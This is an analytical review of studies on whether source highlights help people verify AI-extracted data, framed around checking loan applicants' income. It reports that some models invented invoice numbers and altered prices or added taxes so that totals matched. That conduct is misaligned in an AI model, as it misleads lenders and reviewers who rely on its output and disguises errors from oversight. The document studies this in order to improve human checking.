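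Currency errors are similar. Wang and colleagues report that models often took "$" to mean US dollars without checking the seller's address, which pointed to Canadian or Australian dollars. Google's Gemini-3-Pro made 241 errors in the currency field. A lender that made this mistake with a foreign salary could overstate the income considerably, even though the amount and dollar sign both matched the highlighted region.

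A highlight can reveal a wrong sign if it includes the letters or symbol that mark the sign. A bank may print an overdraft of 300.00 as "300.00 DR", where "DR" means the money is owed. If the field shows a balance of plus 300.00, a box around the whole entry reveals the error, but a box around only the digits leaves out the "DR".

The pay period is harder to check, because the correct value may not be on the page. Suppose another borrower's payslip shows gross pay of 4,250.00 for four weeks. There are 13 such periods in a year, so the monthly income is 4,250.00 × 13 ÷ 12, or 4,604.17. If the software enters 4,250.00 as the monthly income, the digits and label match and the highlighted region is correct. To catch the error, the reviewer has to find the length of the pay period elsewhere on the payslip and convert the pay to a monthly amount.

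### A correct reading that another page changes

Once the employer's letter is back in the file, the value 4,250.00 is a context error. A reviewer wouldn't catch it even with a larger crop of page 1, because the evidence is on page 3.

People made this kind of mistake long before language models. Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*, asked experienced staff who copy data from patients' records what makes the results inaccurate. Three answers concerned the same information appearing in several places, where it could conflict, and three concerned an incomplete review of the record. These are only six of 216 answers, and they are opinions rather than error counts. But both problems occur in the loan file, where the salary appears in two places and the reviewer stops at the first.

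A highlighted region can leave out information that appears elsewhere in the document, even if the two don't contradict each other. Vivekanantha and colleagues give the example of a paper whose table lists the procedures patients had, while a sentence in the text mentions a few patients who had a different procedure. A box around the table would match the extracted list, but the list would be incomplete.

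### Information that was never extracted

Suppose the borrower has a second job and uploads a payslip for 900.00 a month, but the software never extracts it. No box highlights the omitted amount, and the income field still has a value and a source link, so the reviewer sees no sign on the form that anything is missing.

An omission is easier to notice if it leaves a required field empty or if the missing detail is next to something the software did extract. Vivekanantha and colleagues found that most of their models' errors were small omissions, such as giving an average without its range. A reviewer checking the average in the paper might well see the range beside it. On a payslip, a box around the basic pay could lead the reviewer to an overtime payment on the next line, but if the software skipped the whole payslip, there would be no box to draw attention to it.

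*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), the study closest to lending, found that different systems often miss the same information. Four systems searched the annual reports of US companies for numerical thresholds in debt covenants, the conditions a lender sets for a borrower, such as a limit on total debt. Separate language models then read a sample of the reports in full. Among reports where all four systems had found no threshold, about 5% did contain one, or about 1% on a narrower definition. On the broader definition, all four missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that had one. So a lender can't rule out omissions by running a second system and comparing the results. The models that read the full reports may also have missed some thresholds.

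One cause is that the software didn't read the relevant page. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) used language models to look for economic shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis, in companies' annual reports. When one model read only the section on risks, it found a named event in 33.7% of reports. Adding two more sections raised this to 45.6%. Not all of the increase is real, since two other models audited the results and judged that only 25% to 44% of the records fully met the definition. But some facts were clearly outside the risk section. For example, one grocery wholesaler discussed a new accounting law among its risks but gave the $1.3 million cost of complying in another section.

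Checking sources can cause omissions. Gun's original software asked the model to support each item with a quotation and checked that the quotation was in the report. If one quotation failed, it discarded the whole response. For one company, 4 of 32 quotations about risks failed, so the software also discarded a correctly quoted economic shock. Under this rule, only 77.6% of the risk sections had usable results about past and current shocks from all four models in the study. Checking each type of result separately raised this to 98.6%. The same could happen on a review screen if the software drops every value it can't locate. The reviewer would see only values with boxes, so the form would look better supported than it is.

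### Values with no source

Models also invent values, especially when a form has a field for something the document doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible invoice number when the document had none. A missing highlight would be a useful warning here, as with the invented income of 3,500.00.

Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes changed the price of an item on a bill, or added a tax that wasn't there, to make the items add up to the total. These values would pass an automatic arithmetic check, but a reviewer comparing the price with the image would see the change immediately. This is a good reason to show the source even where software can check the sums.

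Some software repairs a failed match, which removes the warning the reviewer would have seen. If a model's quotation wasn't in the report, Gun's software could replace it with the most similar passage. It did this for 2.2% of one model's sampled quotations and 4.1% of another's. In a related study with a stricter version of the repair, two readers each judged 100 replacements and agreed that 74 kept the original meaning and 7 changed it. After such a repair, a reviewer sees a sentence from the document and can't tell that the model wrote something else.

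A source reference from a model that checks the work also offers little protection. In a study of evidence reviews, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a language model to find them. The model accepted all 40 cells whose contents they had swapped with other cells, and cited page numbers for them. It also accepted three of four random pieces of text, citing false page numbers for two.

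### How often each kind occurs

The largest count comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of collecting data for six systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. In one, versions of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did everything. The comparison covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the research institute RTI International funded the work.

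| | AI with human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of available data captured (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of captured data that was right (positive predictive value) | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Gartlehner and colleagues found that missed items were the most frequent error in both processes. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. They don't state in their abstract whether reviewers saw supporting quotes, so neither the accuracy nor the time saved is evidence that source links help.

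Based on the last two rows of the table and the usual definitions of these measures, the AI-assisted process missed roughly 15 items for every wrong entry. The true ratio depends on how the researchers classified partly correct entries. These errors also remained after a person had checked the data. Reviewers may have corrected many wrong entries but overlooked the gaps, as one would expect if they mainly checked the entries they were shown.

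An earlier, much smaller test without a human check showed a similar pattern. Gartlehner's slides, *AI data extraction*, list six errors by Claude in 160 items: four omissions, one rounding error and one case of wrong and invented data.

Simmons and colleagues found a very different mix of errors when they assessed 173 fields that an older open model, Llama 3 70B, extracted from 24 papers. Only 42% of the fields were fully accurate, while 28% had minor errors, 21% had major errors, 4.6% were missing and 1.2% were invented. Most of the rest involved information that the paper didn't state. Minor errors included small missing details, so the 4.6% undercounts omissions. Even so, misrepresented information was clearly a bigger problem than empty fields. Many fields asked for a summary, such as a study's outcomes, which gives a model more ways to be wrong than a request for a number.

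More recent models did better in the orthopaedic study by Vivekanantha and colleagues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully correct in 315 of 384 fields (82%), both partly correct in 28, and both incorrect in 15. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct in 95% of fields, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 339 fields, or 88%. In most of the fields where at least one model fell short, both did, so disagreement between them would have exposed only a minority of the problems.

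Fewer error counts are available for business documents. Wang and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini-3-Pro with those of their trained version of Qwen3-VL-4B. Gemini made 599 reasoning errors, such as guessing a city from a currency symbol, invented 516 values and made 199 formatting errors. The Qwen model's most common errors were 849 missing values and 727 misread ones, and it invented 248. A reviewer can see a misread number directly in a highlighted box, but the box may not contain the evidence needed to correct a guessed city, so the same review screen would be more useful with one model than with the other.

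### What share a box can help with

These studies don't support a single percentage for the share of errors a highlight can reveal. Of the Qwen model's 1,824 missing, misread and invented values, 40% were misreadings, which a reviewer could catch by comparing the value with the image. A missing box could also alert the reviewer to some of the invented values. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, wrong entries made up only about 6% of the remaining errors on the rough calculation above, and the rest had no extracted value to link to a source. In the study by Simmons and colleagues, 85 of the 101 fields that weren't fully accurate had minor or major errors. A link could have taken the reviewer to the relevant passage in many of those cases, but the reviewer would have had to read and understand it.

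None of these studies counted errors on payslips or mortgage applications. Most of the figures come from medical papers, which are long and often describe the same thing in several places. Omissions within one payslip are probably rarer, because a payslip is short and its numbers are labelled, while poor phone photos should make misreadings more common. Both differences would make the highlight box more useful. A complete loan file is more like the medical papers, since it can run to hundreds of pages and a letter or a second payslip can change the answer. For omissions across a loan file, the covenant study is a better guide than the receipts, and it found that four systems shared some omissions.

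## Does showing the source make checking faster or more accurate?

Much of the evidence on source links comes from systematic reviews in medicine. For these reviews, researchers fill in a long form from each paper, and a colleague often checks the entries against the text, much as a reviewer checks a loan form against a payslip. Other experiments used sports statistics and scanned images. None of these studies involved bank staff or loan files, so they are only a guide to how source links would affect loan checking.

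### A trial with links placed by hand

Data Abstraction Assistant (DAA) is free software that shows a research paper next to the form. *Data Abstraction Assistant (DAA)*, an early account by its developers, explains that the first person flags the text, table or figure containing each answer. A second person can then click a flag to jump to the flagged passage, table or figure.

In 2019, Li, Saldanha and colleagues, in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency*, compared three methods:

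- Links plus verification: one person fills in the form and places the flags, and a second person checks the entries and can change them.
- Ordinary verification: the same, without flags.
- Independent extraction: both people fill in the form separately, then compare their answers and settle any differences.

In *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025), 52 participants worked in 26 pairs. Each pair had one person who had written at least three published systematic reviews and one with less experience. The more experienced person did the checking. Each pair extracted data from six papers, two by each method, in random order. Two experienced reviewers had prepared an answer key, and an entry counted as an error if it was wrong or missing.

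| Method | Errors | Time per paper, compared with links plus verification |
|---|---|---|
| Links plus verification | 17% | – |
| Ordinary verification | 16% | 20 minutes less (95% confidence interval 1 to 40) |
| Independent extraction | 15% | 46 minutes more (26 to 66) |

Li and colleagues compared the error rates using odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of errors divided by the number of correct entries, so error rates of 17% and 16% give odds of 17/83 and 16/84, a ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was also 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.17). The odds of an error were 1.12 times as high with links as with independent extraction (1.03 to 1.22).

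If ordinary verification leaves 16% errors, the ends of the first interval, odds ratios of 0.99 and 1.17, correspond to error rates of 15.9% and 18.2% with links. The links may have made no difference or added about two errors per hundred entries, but the interval allows for an improvement of at most about 0.1 percentage points. There were still errors to catch, since every method left at least 15% of entries wrong or missing.

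One likely reason is that some errors were omissions, and people can't flag information they overlooked. Another is that a flag directs the checker to the passage the first person relied on, even if it was the wrong one.

### What the extra 20 minutes paid for

The time result sounds bad for source links, but people had to place these links by hand. The trial's protocol, Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, defines the time as the total for both people, including checking and discussion. The difference between the two kinds of verification is therefore

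extra time = time spent placing flags − time the flags saved afterwards

The total time can't show whether the second person checked faster. It would be the same if placing the flags took 30 minutes and saved 10 minutes later, or if it took 15 minutes and added 5 to the rest of the work.

The forms had a median of 121 items per paper, according to *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, a conference abstract by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues. As a rough estimate, 20 minutes spread over 121 items is about 10 seconds each, which is a plausible time for marking a passage. If marking took that long, the flags saved the checker little or nothing, but if it took a few seconds longer, they may have saved the checker a useful amount of time. The trial's data became public in December 2025, and if they record the two people's times separately, someone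 could now work out whether the flags saved the checker time.

The conference abstract reports somewhat different results for the same trial. Error rates were 18% with links, 17% with ordinary verification and 17% with independent extraction. Verification took about 90 minutes per paper with or without links, and independent extraction took 142. The later journal article is the better source, but its estimate that links added 20 minutes is uncertain, because the confidence interval almost reaches zero and the participants timed themselves.

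The tool "saves time", as the abstract's title says, but only compared with independent extraction. Ordinary verification saved just as much time, so the saving came from having one person fill in the form instead of two.

A lender's software places its links automatically, which removes the work of placing them by hand, the main burden in this trial. But the person who placed a flag knew where they had found the answer, whereas software that extracts a value and then searches the document for it may highlight a place it never used. If reviewers have to move misplaced boxes, some of the manual work returns.

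### Links that cost the reviewer nothing

Two studies measured how long people took when software supplied the links, and both found savings of about a fifth.

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, tested a method called SymGen. A language model writes a text about a table of data, but puts a reference to a table cell wherever a number or name belongs. Other software then replaces each reference with the cell's contents. Each filled-in value is therefore linked to its exact source, with no need to search for it afterwards.

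The experiment had 60 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read four summaries of basketball games, each beside a table of the game's statistics, and decided whether each summary contained an error. For two of the summaries, participants could hover over a number to highlight its source in the table and see a short description of the statistic. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing one planted error.

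With the links, participants took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary, 21% less than the 2.50 minutes without them. They also rated the task easier (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.63) and were slightly more confident in their answers (4.63, compared with 4.44). People did the checking in both conditions and only the links differed, although MIT EECS's news article *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* compares the speed with "manual procedures".

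The other study is closer to ordinary data extraction. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ExaCT, a tool that searches reports of medical trials for 21 standard facts, such as the sample size and the dose. For most of these facts, it shows up to five sentences that may contain the answer and highlights the most promising words. The reviewer can accept or change its selections.

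Three experienced reviewers worked on 75 papers. Each reviewer used the tool only on papers they hadn't already worked on, so familiarity with the papers couldn't explain the saving.

| Task | Median time per paper | Total for 75 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction by hand | 16.4 minutes | 21.6 hours |
| Extraction with ExaCT | 13.8 minutes | 17.9 hours |
| Checking a colleague's extraction, without the tool | 8.0 minutes | 10.7 hours |

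ExaCT reduced total extraction time by 17%, which Gates and colleagues attribute to reviewers finding the relevant text more quickly. The rest of the work often resembled extraction by hand, because only about half of the tool's answers were fully correct and reviewers had to add or change the others. ExaCT's developers had trained it on papers published before 2010, and answers from current language models would probably need fewer corrections.

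In the last row of the table, reviewers checked 21 facts without any links in 8 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. Even a link that made checking instant could save no more than that per fact in this kind of work. However, these reviewers had a lot of practice, and the facts were relatively easy to find. Links could save more time on harder items or with less experienced staff, because checking would take longer without them.

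### Faster, but no more errors found

The two experiments that measured whether people caught errors show little sign that reviewers who can check each value faster use the time saved to check more carefully.

In the SymGen study, participants were equally likely to find an error with and without links. This is surprising, because the links should have made the planted errors quite easy to see. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made each error by replacing a reference with one to a different statistic whose value was within two units of the right one. In a practice example, the summary said that Stephen Curry scored 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 revealed this selection error, because the description beside the number identified it as his team's three-point shooting percentage.

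Torroba Hennigen and colleagues say the result makes sense because links don't change whether a text is correct and should only make checking easier, but that doesn't explain why easier checking didn't catch more errors. A better explanation may be that participants earned extra for correct answers and could search the table for as long as they liked. One participant wrote that it was still possible to compare the data without the links, but "it just took longer to find each piece". Under those conditions, links would save time rather than improve accuracy. A reviewer with a queue of loan files might give up the search, in which case a link could prevent some errors.

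The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Sixty people judged two summaries each, which gives at most 120 judgements with links and 120 without. If people were right about 80% of the time, chance could hide or produce a difference of around ten percentage points. The DAA trial had far more entries per person, so it is better evidence that links don't automatically reduce errors, at least when the checker already has the document open and the form contains many possible omissions.

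Gates and colleagues did not formally compare the accuracy of assisted and manual extractions. Reviewers may therefore have accepted more wrong answers from the tool, which would make the 17% saving less valuable.

Highlighting did improve performance when people only had to copy text. *Effect of Task Presentation on the Performance of Crowd Workers* (Sampath, Rajeshuni and colleagues, 2013) compared three screen designs for extracting text from scanned images, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The designs differed in how much the target fields stood out and how much the workers had to remember. Workers did better when the target fields were more visible.

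Alagarai Sampath, Rajeshuni and Indurkhya (2014), in *Cognitively inspired task design to improve user performance on crowdsourcing platforms*, extended this to six designs and added laboratory tests with an eye tracker. Highlighting the target fields again improved performance, but reducing the number of distracting items on the screen did not. Showing people where to look therefore seems to matter more than removing clutter from the page.

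This is encouraging for catching transcription errors. If software reads 4,250.00 as 4,260.00, the reviewer's job is close to what these workers did, which was to read the marked characters and type them. But the workers started with no suggested answer, so they had to read every digit. A reviewer looking at a completed field can glance at the two numbers and press Enter. The experiments also made the right field stand out, while a lender's software can highlight the wrong one.

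### Less searching or less reading

Lin and colleagues ran a small user study of BLIP, their software that keeps only the sentences needed to reproduce an answer. Eight participants judged a language model's answers about four documents: a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. Sometimes they saw BLIP's evidence, sometimes passages that a standard retrieval tool had picked as relevant, and sometimes no evidence.

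When participants had no evidence, or the evidence wasn't good enough, they often used keyword search instead. They typically tried about two searches and skimmed 18 matches to find the relevant text. One participant worried about having chosen the wrong keywords. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's evidence 4.75 on average and that of the retrieved passages 3.1. They thought BLIP had shown the right amount of text 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the other tool.

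These are opinions from eight people, and Lin and colleagues don't report whether the evidence made participants faster or helped them spot wrong answers. The searches still show how much work a good link could remove. Readers sometimes had to go back to the document even with BLIP's evidence. In one case, the evidence mentioned a "reporting officer" but didn't make clear whether that officer had used force, which the question was about.

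All of these studies changed how easily people could find the right place. They differ in what people had to do once they got there:

| Study | What the software located | What the person still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The passage a colleague had flagged | Check a colleague's entry and look for anything missing |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | The cell that supplied a number | Decide whether it was the right statistic |
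| Gates and colleagues | Sentences likely to contain an answer | Choose, correct and complete the answer |
| Sampath and colleagues; Alagarai Sampath and colleagues | The field to copy | Type the characters |
| Lin and colleagues | Sentences that reproduce an answer | Judge whether they support the answer |

Performance improved most clearly in copying, where most of the task is finding the right place. A loan reviewer often has to decide whether a correctly copied number is the right one, as people did in the SymGen study. That decision still takes time after the reviewer has followed the link to the source.

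A time saving from source links is hard to interpret, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reviewer without a link needs 20 seconds to find the gross pay in a file, 3 seconds to compare the digits, and 7 seconds to read the label and the pay period. A link that removes only the search cuts the check from 30 seconds to 10. If the reviewer also stops reading the label and pay period, the check takes 3 seconds. That looks more efficient, but the reviewer has skipped the step that catches selection errors and wrong pay periods.

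Most of the time saved in the SymGen study probably came from less searching. The games in the collection average about 644 data items each, so finding one number by eye is slow. Error detection didn't get worse, which suggests that participants didn't simply skip the judgement. For ExaCT, Gates and colleagues' account also points to less searching. But they didn't record what people read, and an experienced reviewer who goes straight to a highlighted sentence will read less of the paper.

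In long files, the two kinds of saving are hard to separate. Lin and colleagues describe a project to build a database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases, with over 1.5 million pages. The journalists often reviewed whole documents of dozens of pages by hand. An engineer built a keyword search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain", which cut review time to a seventh. That is a far larger saving than in either timed experiment, but much of it came from not reading pages, which meant that relevant passages were missed. The search also produced many false matches.

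Lin and colleagues calculate "human review effort" from the length of the evidence, without involving any people, and count less reading as a pure gain. They assume that a person reads only the evidence if it reproduces the model's answer, and also reads the whole document if it doesn't. BLIP scores between 3% and 12% of the document's length on five sets of questions. This is a reasonable way to compare tools that look for evidence, but not to estimate how much staff time a lender can safely save. In the invented loan file, reading only the payslip line would count as a successful, low-effort check, although the income is wrong.

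A source link can't save much time on a one-page payslip, because the reviewer would find the number quickly anyway. In a file of hundreds of pages, it could save minutes per field. But long files are also the most likely to have another page that changes the answer, so a large measured time saving needs a closer look than a small one.

### What vendors' time savings include

Vendors report larger effects. LandingAI's *Building Human-in-the-Loop Review Workflows for Document AI* says that a large international bank reduced manual review time by 40–60% using LandingAI's extraction software. The bank was reviewing packages of 200 to 300 pages in several languages for "know your customer" checks, which establish who a bank's clients are. LandingAI also says that showing the source region cuts a review from minutes to seconds.

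That may well be true of individual fields, but the bank's figure doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting. The software also extracts the values, and the workflow LandingAI recommends sends only fields with low confidence scores to a person. Either could save a lot of time without highlighting. LandingAI also describes the reviewer's task as "a confirm-or-correct action rather than a full document read", so part of the saving may come from reviewers reading fewer pages. The article doesn't report how many errors remained after either process.

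Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, says that checking "doesn't offset time savings" from extraction because every extracted value is one click from a supporting quote, table or figure. This is plausible, since the link saves reviewers from searching for the source. But Elicit is promoting its own product and doesn't compare the software with and without the links.

The ExaCT study shows how much the choice of comparison can inflate a saving. Gates and colleagues also estimated that replacing the first of two reviewers entirely with the tool would cut total time from 32.3 hours to 17.9, a saving of 45%. Of the 14.4 hours saved, 10.7 would come from dropping the separate check by a second person and only 3.7 from working with the tool. Vendors who compare a new process with an old one can also drop a check without pointing it out.

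A lender could isolate the effect of the link by giving reviewers the same extracted values, confidence scores and documents, but turning the link on for only half of the files. It would need to time the checks and count the remaining errors. The SymGen experiment used nearly this design, and its time saving of about 20% is a more cautious starting estimate than 40–60%. The 20% figure comes from checking statistics in a single table, so it could be too high for a payslip and too low for a long loan file.

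### A record of where the value came from

Source links that the lender saves also let someone find out later where a value came from, even if the links didn't make the review faster or help catch errors. Li and colleagues give this as a main reason to use DAA despite its results on time and errors. They call the audit trail crucial for reproducible research, because another researcher can trace each number back to the paper.

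A lender could use such a record to handle a complaint or investigate a bad loan. If the income field contains 4,250.00, an investigator could follow the saved link to the payslip's gross pay in seconds and see that the digits were correct and the problem was the missed letter on page 3. Without the link, they would have to search the file and guess whether the number came from the payslip or the bank statement. If the same mistake appeared in many files, the lender would know to change how its staff handle letters about pay instead of buying better OCR.

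LandingAI recommends saving the original extracted value, its confidence score, the source region, the reviewer's identity, any correction and the time. Without the original value, the lender can't tell whether the software got a value right or the reviewer corrected it.

A record of where a value came from is useful only if it stays attached to the right document. Jap, Saldanha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Response to ‘Increasing value and reducing waste in data extraction’* that different PDF versions of the same paper can have text and tables in different positions or on different pages. They argue that a saved location should come with the source itself, or with a link through a service such as DAA. The same problem could arise if a borrower replaces a blurred payslip with a better scan. The old coordinates might then mark the wrong figure, such as net pay, or an empty margin,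 so the lender should keep the exact file the reviewer saw.

An audit trail can also appear to prove more than it does. A record that a reviewer confirmed 4,250.00 at a certain time, with a box around the gross pay, doesn't prove that the reviewer read the text in the box. A box found by searching may not even show where the software got the number, so the lender should also record how the software made each automatic link. With that addition, the audit trail takes none of the reviewer's time and could justify keeping source links even if they turned out to make checking no faster.

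## Do highlights make reviewers accept wrong values?

A source link that saves time could still do harm if the highlight makes a wrong value look more convincing. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found no sign of this with basketball statistics, but their links revealed the planted errors. In a loan file, the highlighted text often matches the wrong value. An experiment with maths and reading problems is closer to that situation, and its highlights made people accept more wrong answers.

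### Sixty-three students, with and without highlights

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models add highlights to this reasoning. The model first repeats the question and marks the key facts in different colours, then writes its answer using the same colour wherever it relies on one of those facts. A reader who sees a price in the reasoning can find where it came from by looking for its colour in the question. The colours work much like a source link, except that the source is a short text on the same screen.

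For the user study, the researchers chose 120 highlighted answers, half of them wrong. Half of the 120 came from arithmetic word problems and half from questions about a passage of text. The researchers then made a copy of each answer without the highlights, so both versions had the same wording.

The participants were 63 undergraduate and graduate students. Each judged whether ten answers were correct, and the answers they saw were either all highlighted or all plain. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

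| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.48% (± 20.28) | 78.82% (± 28.26) |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.83% (± 30.13) | 72.21% (± 21.99) |

Highlights cut the time by 24%. They also raised the share of wrong answers that students accepted from about 28% to 45%.

The spreads are wide, partly because each student saw only about five wrong answers, so a single misjudgement moved a score by about 20 points. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test for these results. If the spreads are standard deviations between students and the two groups were about the same size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy on wrong answers runs from about 4 to 31 percentage points. For correct answers, it runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 18. The harm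 is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain, and the benefit could be due to chance.

The scoring rule may also have produced some of the benefit. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would lower their score on correct answers and raise it on wrong ones. If 7% of the unhighlighted answers timed out and none of the highlighted ones did, accuracy on correct unhighlighted answers would be about 85% without the time-outs, the same as with highlights. Accuracy on wrong unhighlighted answers would still be about 70%, well above the 55% with highlights. Time-outs could explain the whole gain on correct answers but only a small part of the loss on wrong ones.

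### The wrong answers that students accepted

Nguyen and colleagues give four examples of wrong answers that fooled students. In one, the question was how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentions kicks of 46 and 19 yards and, two sentences later, a game-ending kick of 37 yards. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two". A student who followed the highlights would find both kicks in the passage and could easily miss the third. A reviewer checking a loan form could make the same mistake if the software links the income field to only one of two payslips.

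In another example, a man is raising money for a festival that costs 420. He has 90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost, or 84. The model highlighted the right facts but forgot to subtract the club's contribution, so it answered 330 instead of 246. In one of the remaining two cases, the model was asked where an uprising started but counted regions it spread to later. In the other, it calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

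A student couldn't have caught any of these errors by checking that the highlighted facts matched the question. They are more like omissions, selection errors and wrong calculations on a loan form than misread digits. The researchers picked these cases because they had fooled people, so they don't show how common each kind was among the 60 wrong answers. But if most were like these, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a highlight would help a reviewer notice that 4,250.00 has become 4,260.00.

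### Worse judgement or readier acceptance

Students who saw highlights accepted more wrong answers and, at least on the recorded figures, more correct ones. They may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may have needed less evidence to accept an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance usually miss the second kind of change because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI.

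Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell correct values from wrong ones from their tendency to accept values. It assumes that each value gives the reviewer an impression of how right it looks. Correct values look more right on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer accepts anything above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

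d′ = z(share of correct values accepted) − z(share of wrong values accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct values accepted) + z(share of wrong values accepted)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the reviewer tends to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the theory to people who take advice from AI, uses the same convention.

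| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| z(correct answers accepted) | 1.014 | 0.800 |
| z(wrong answers accepted) | −0.121 | −0.589 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Criterion, c | −0.45 | −0.11 |

Sensitivity and criterion both changed in ways that increase accepted errors, but the change in criterion seems to have mattered more. If students had kept the higher sensitivity of 1.39 but shifted their criterion to −0.45, they would have accepted about 40% of wrong answers. So of the 17-point rise, from 28% to 45%, roughly 12 points come from students being more willing to accept answers and 5 from their being less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

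These figures are approximate because they use group averages, while a proper analysis would start from each student's answers. With so few wrong answers per student, many individual scores will be 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to add one half to each count before calculating the rates. The time-out rule also affects these figures, because it counts slow students as reluctant to accept.

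A shift towards accepting is sometimes the right response. If nearly all values are correct, a reviewer should need a good reason to query one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best cut-off, which can be simplified to

threshold = (share of values that are correct ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false query ÷ cost of a missed error)

The threshold is a likelihood ratio, so at a threshold of 5, the reviewer should query a value only if what they see is at least five times as likely when the value is wrong as when it is correct. If 2% of values are wrong, the first part of the formula is 98 ÷ 2 = 49. The reviewer should then lean towards accepting unless a missed error is at least 49 times as bad as a false query.

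### What this would mean for a thousand values

Suppose a lender's software fills in 1,000 values and 20 are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers behave like the students, except that where a student would reject an answer, a reviewer queries the value by looking into it further or asking a colleague.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values accepted, out of 20 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
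| Correct values queried, out of 980 | 152 | 208 |

With highlights, reviewers accept about 3.5 more wrong values but make about 55 fewer false queries. Their overall accuracy is about 83.9%, compared with 78.7% without highlights. Highlights improve overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 25% of the values are wrong.

In a similar calculation, Nguyen and colleagues combine their students' accuracy with the accuracy of five models on 17 sets of questions, and estimate that highlights would raise the accuracy of human checking by 3.33 percentage points on average. This estimate includes gains from highlights making the models' own answers more accurate. On one set of reading questions, where the models still got 28% to 41% wrong with highlights, the estimate falls by about 2 points.

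But overall accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers when errors are rare. A person who accepted all 1,000 values without looking would be right 98% of the time, more often than either group, but would catch no errors. The lender needs to compare the cost of a missed error with the cost of a false query. In this example, highlights lead to 55.5 fewer false queries and 3.5 more missed errors, or about 16 fewer false queries for each additional missed error. Highlights are therefore the worse choice if a missed error costs more than about 16 false queries.

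The break-even point depends heavily on how often the software is wrong:

break-even cost = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (5.66 ÷ 17.38)

The last two numbers are the percentage-point gain from highlights on correct answers and the loss on wrong ones. If 10% of values are wrong, highlights do more harm than good once a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a false query. If 1% are wrong, it has to be about 32 times as bad. Highlights look better as the software improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to miss and more correct values they might otherwise query needlessly.

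If each false query takes five minutes to resolve, 16 take 80 minutes. Approving a mortgage on an income of 4,250.00 that should be 3,400.00 could easily cost a lender more than that time is worth, but a wrong middle initial in an unused field probably wouldn't.

The calculation leaves out the time that highlights save. The students saved about 15 seconds per answer. Over 1,000 values, that is 4.2 hours, or about 72 minutes for each extra missed error. A lender would save less, because checking a payslip figure takes much less time than checking a maths answer. The break-even figure of 16 is also very uncertain. If the true gain on correct answers was zero, speed would be the only benefit to set against the missed errors.

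### Errors are rarer in real work

Half of the students' answers were wrong, and they had reason to suspect all of them. A reviewer who has confirmed 200 correct values in a row may expect the next one to be correct too. Research on searching for rare things, such as tumours in scans and weapons in luggage, suggests that this expectation makes people miss more of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security staff also show the effect, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

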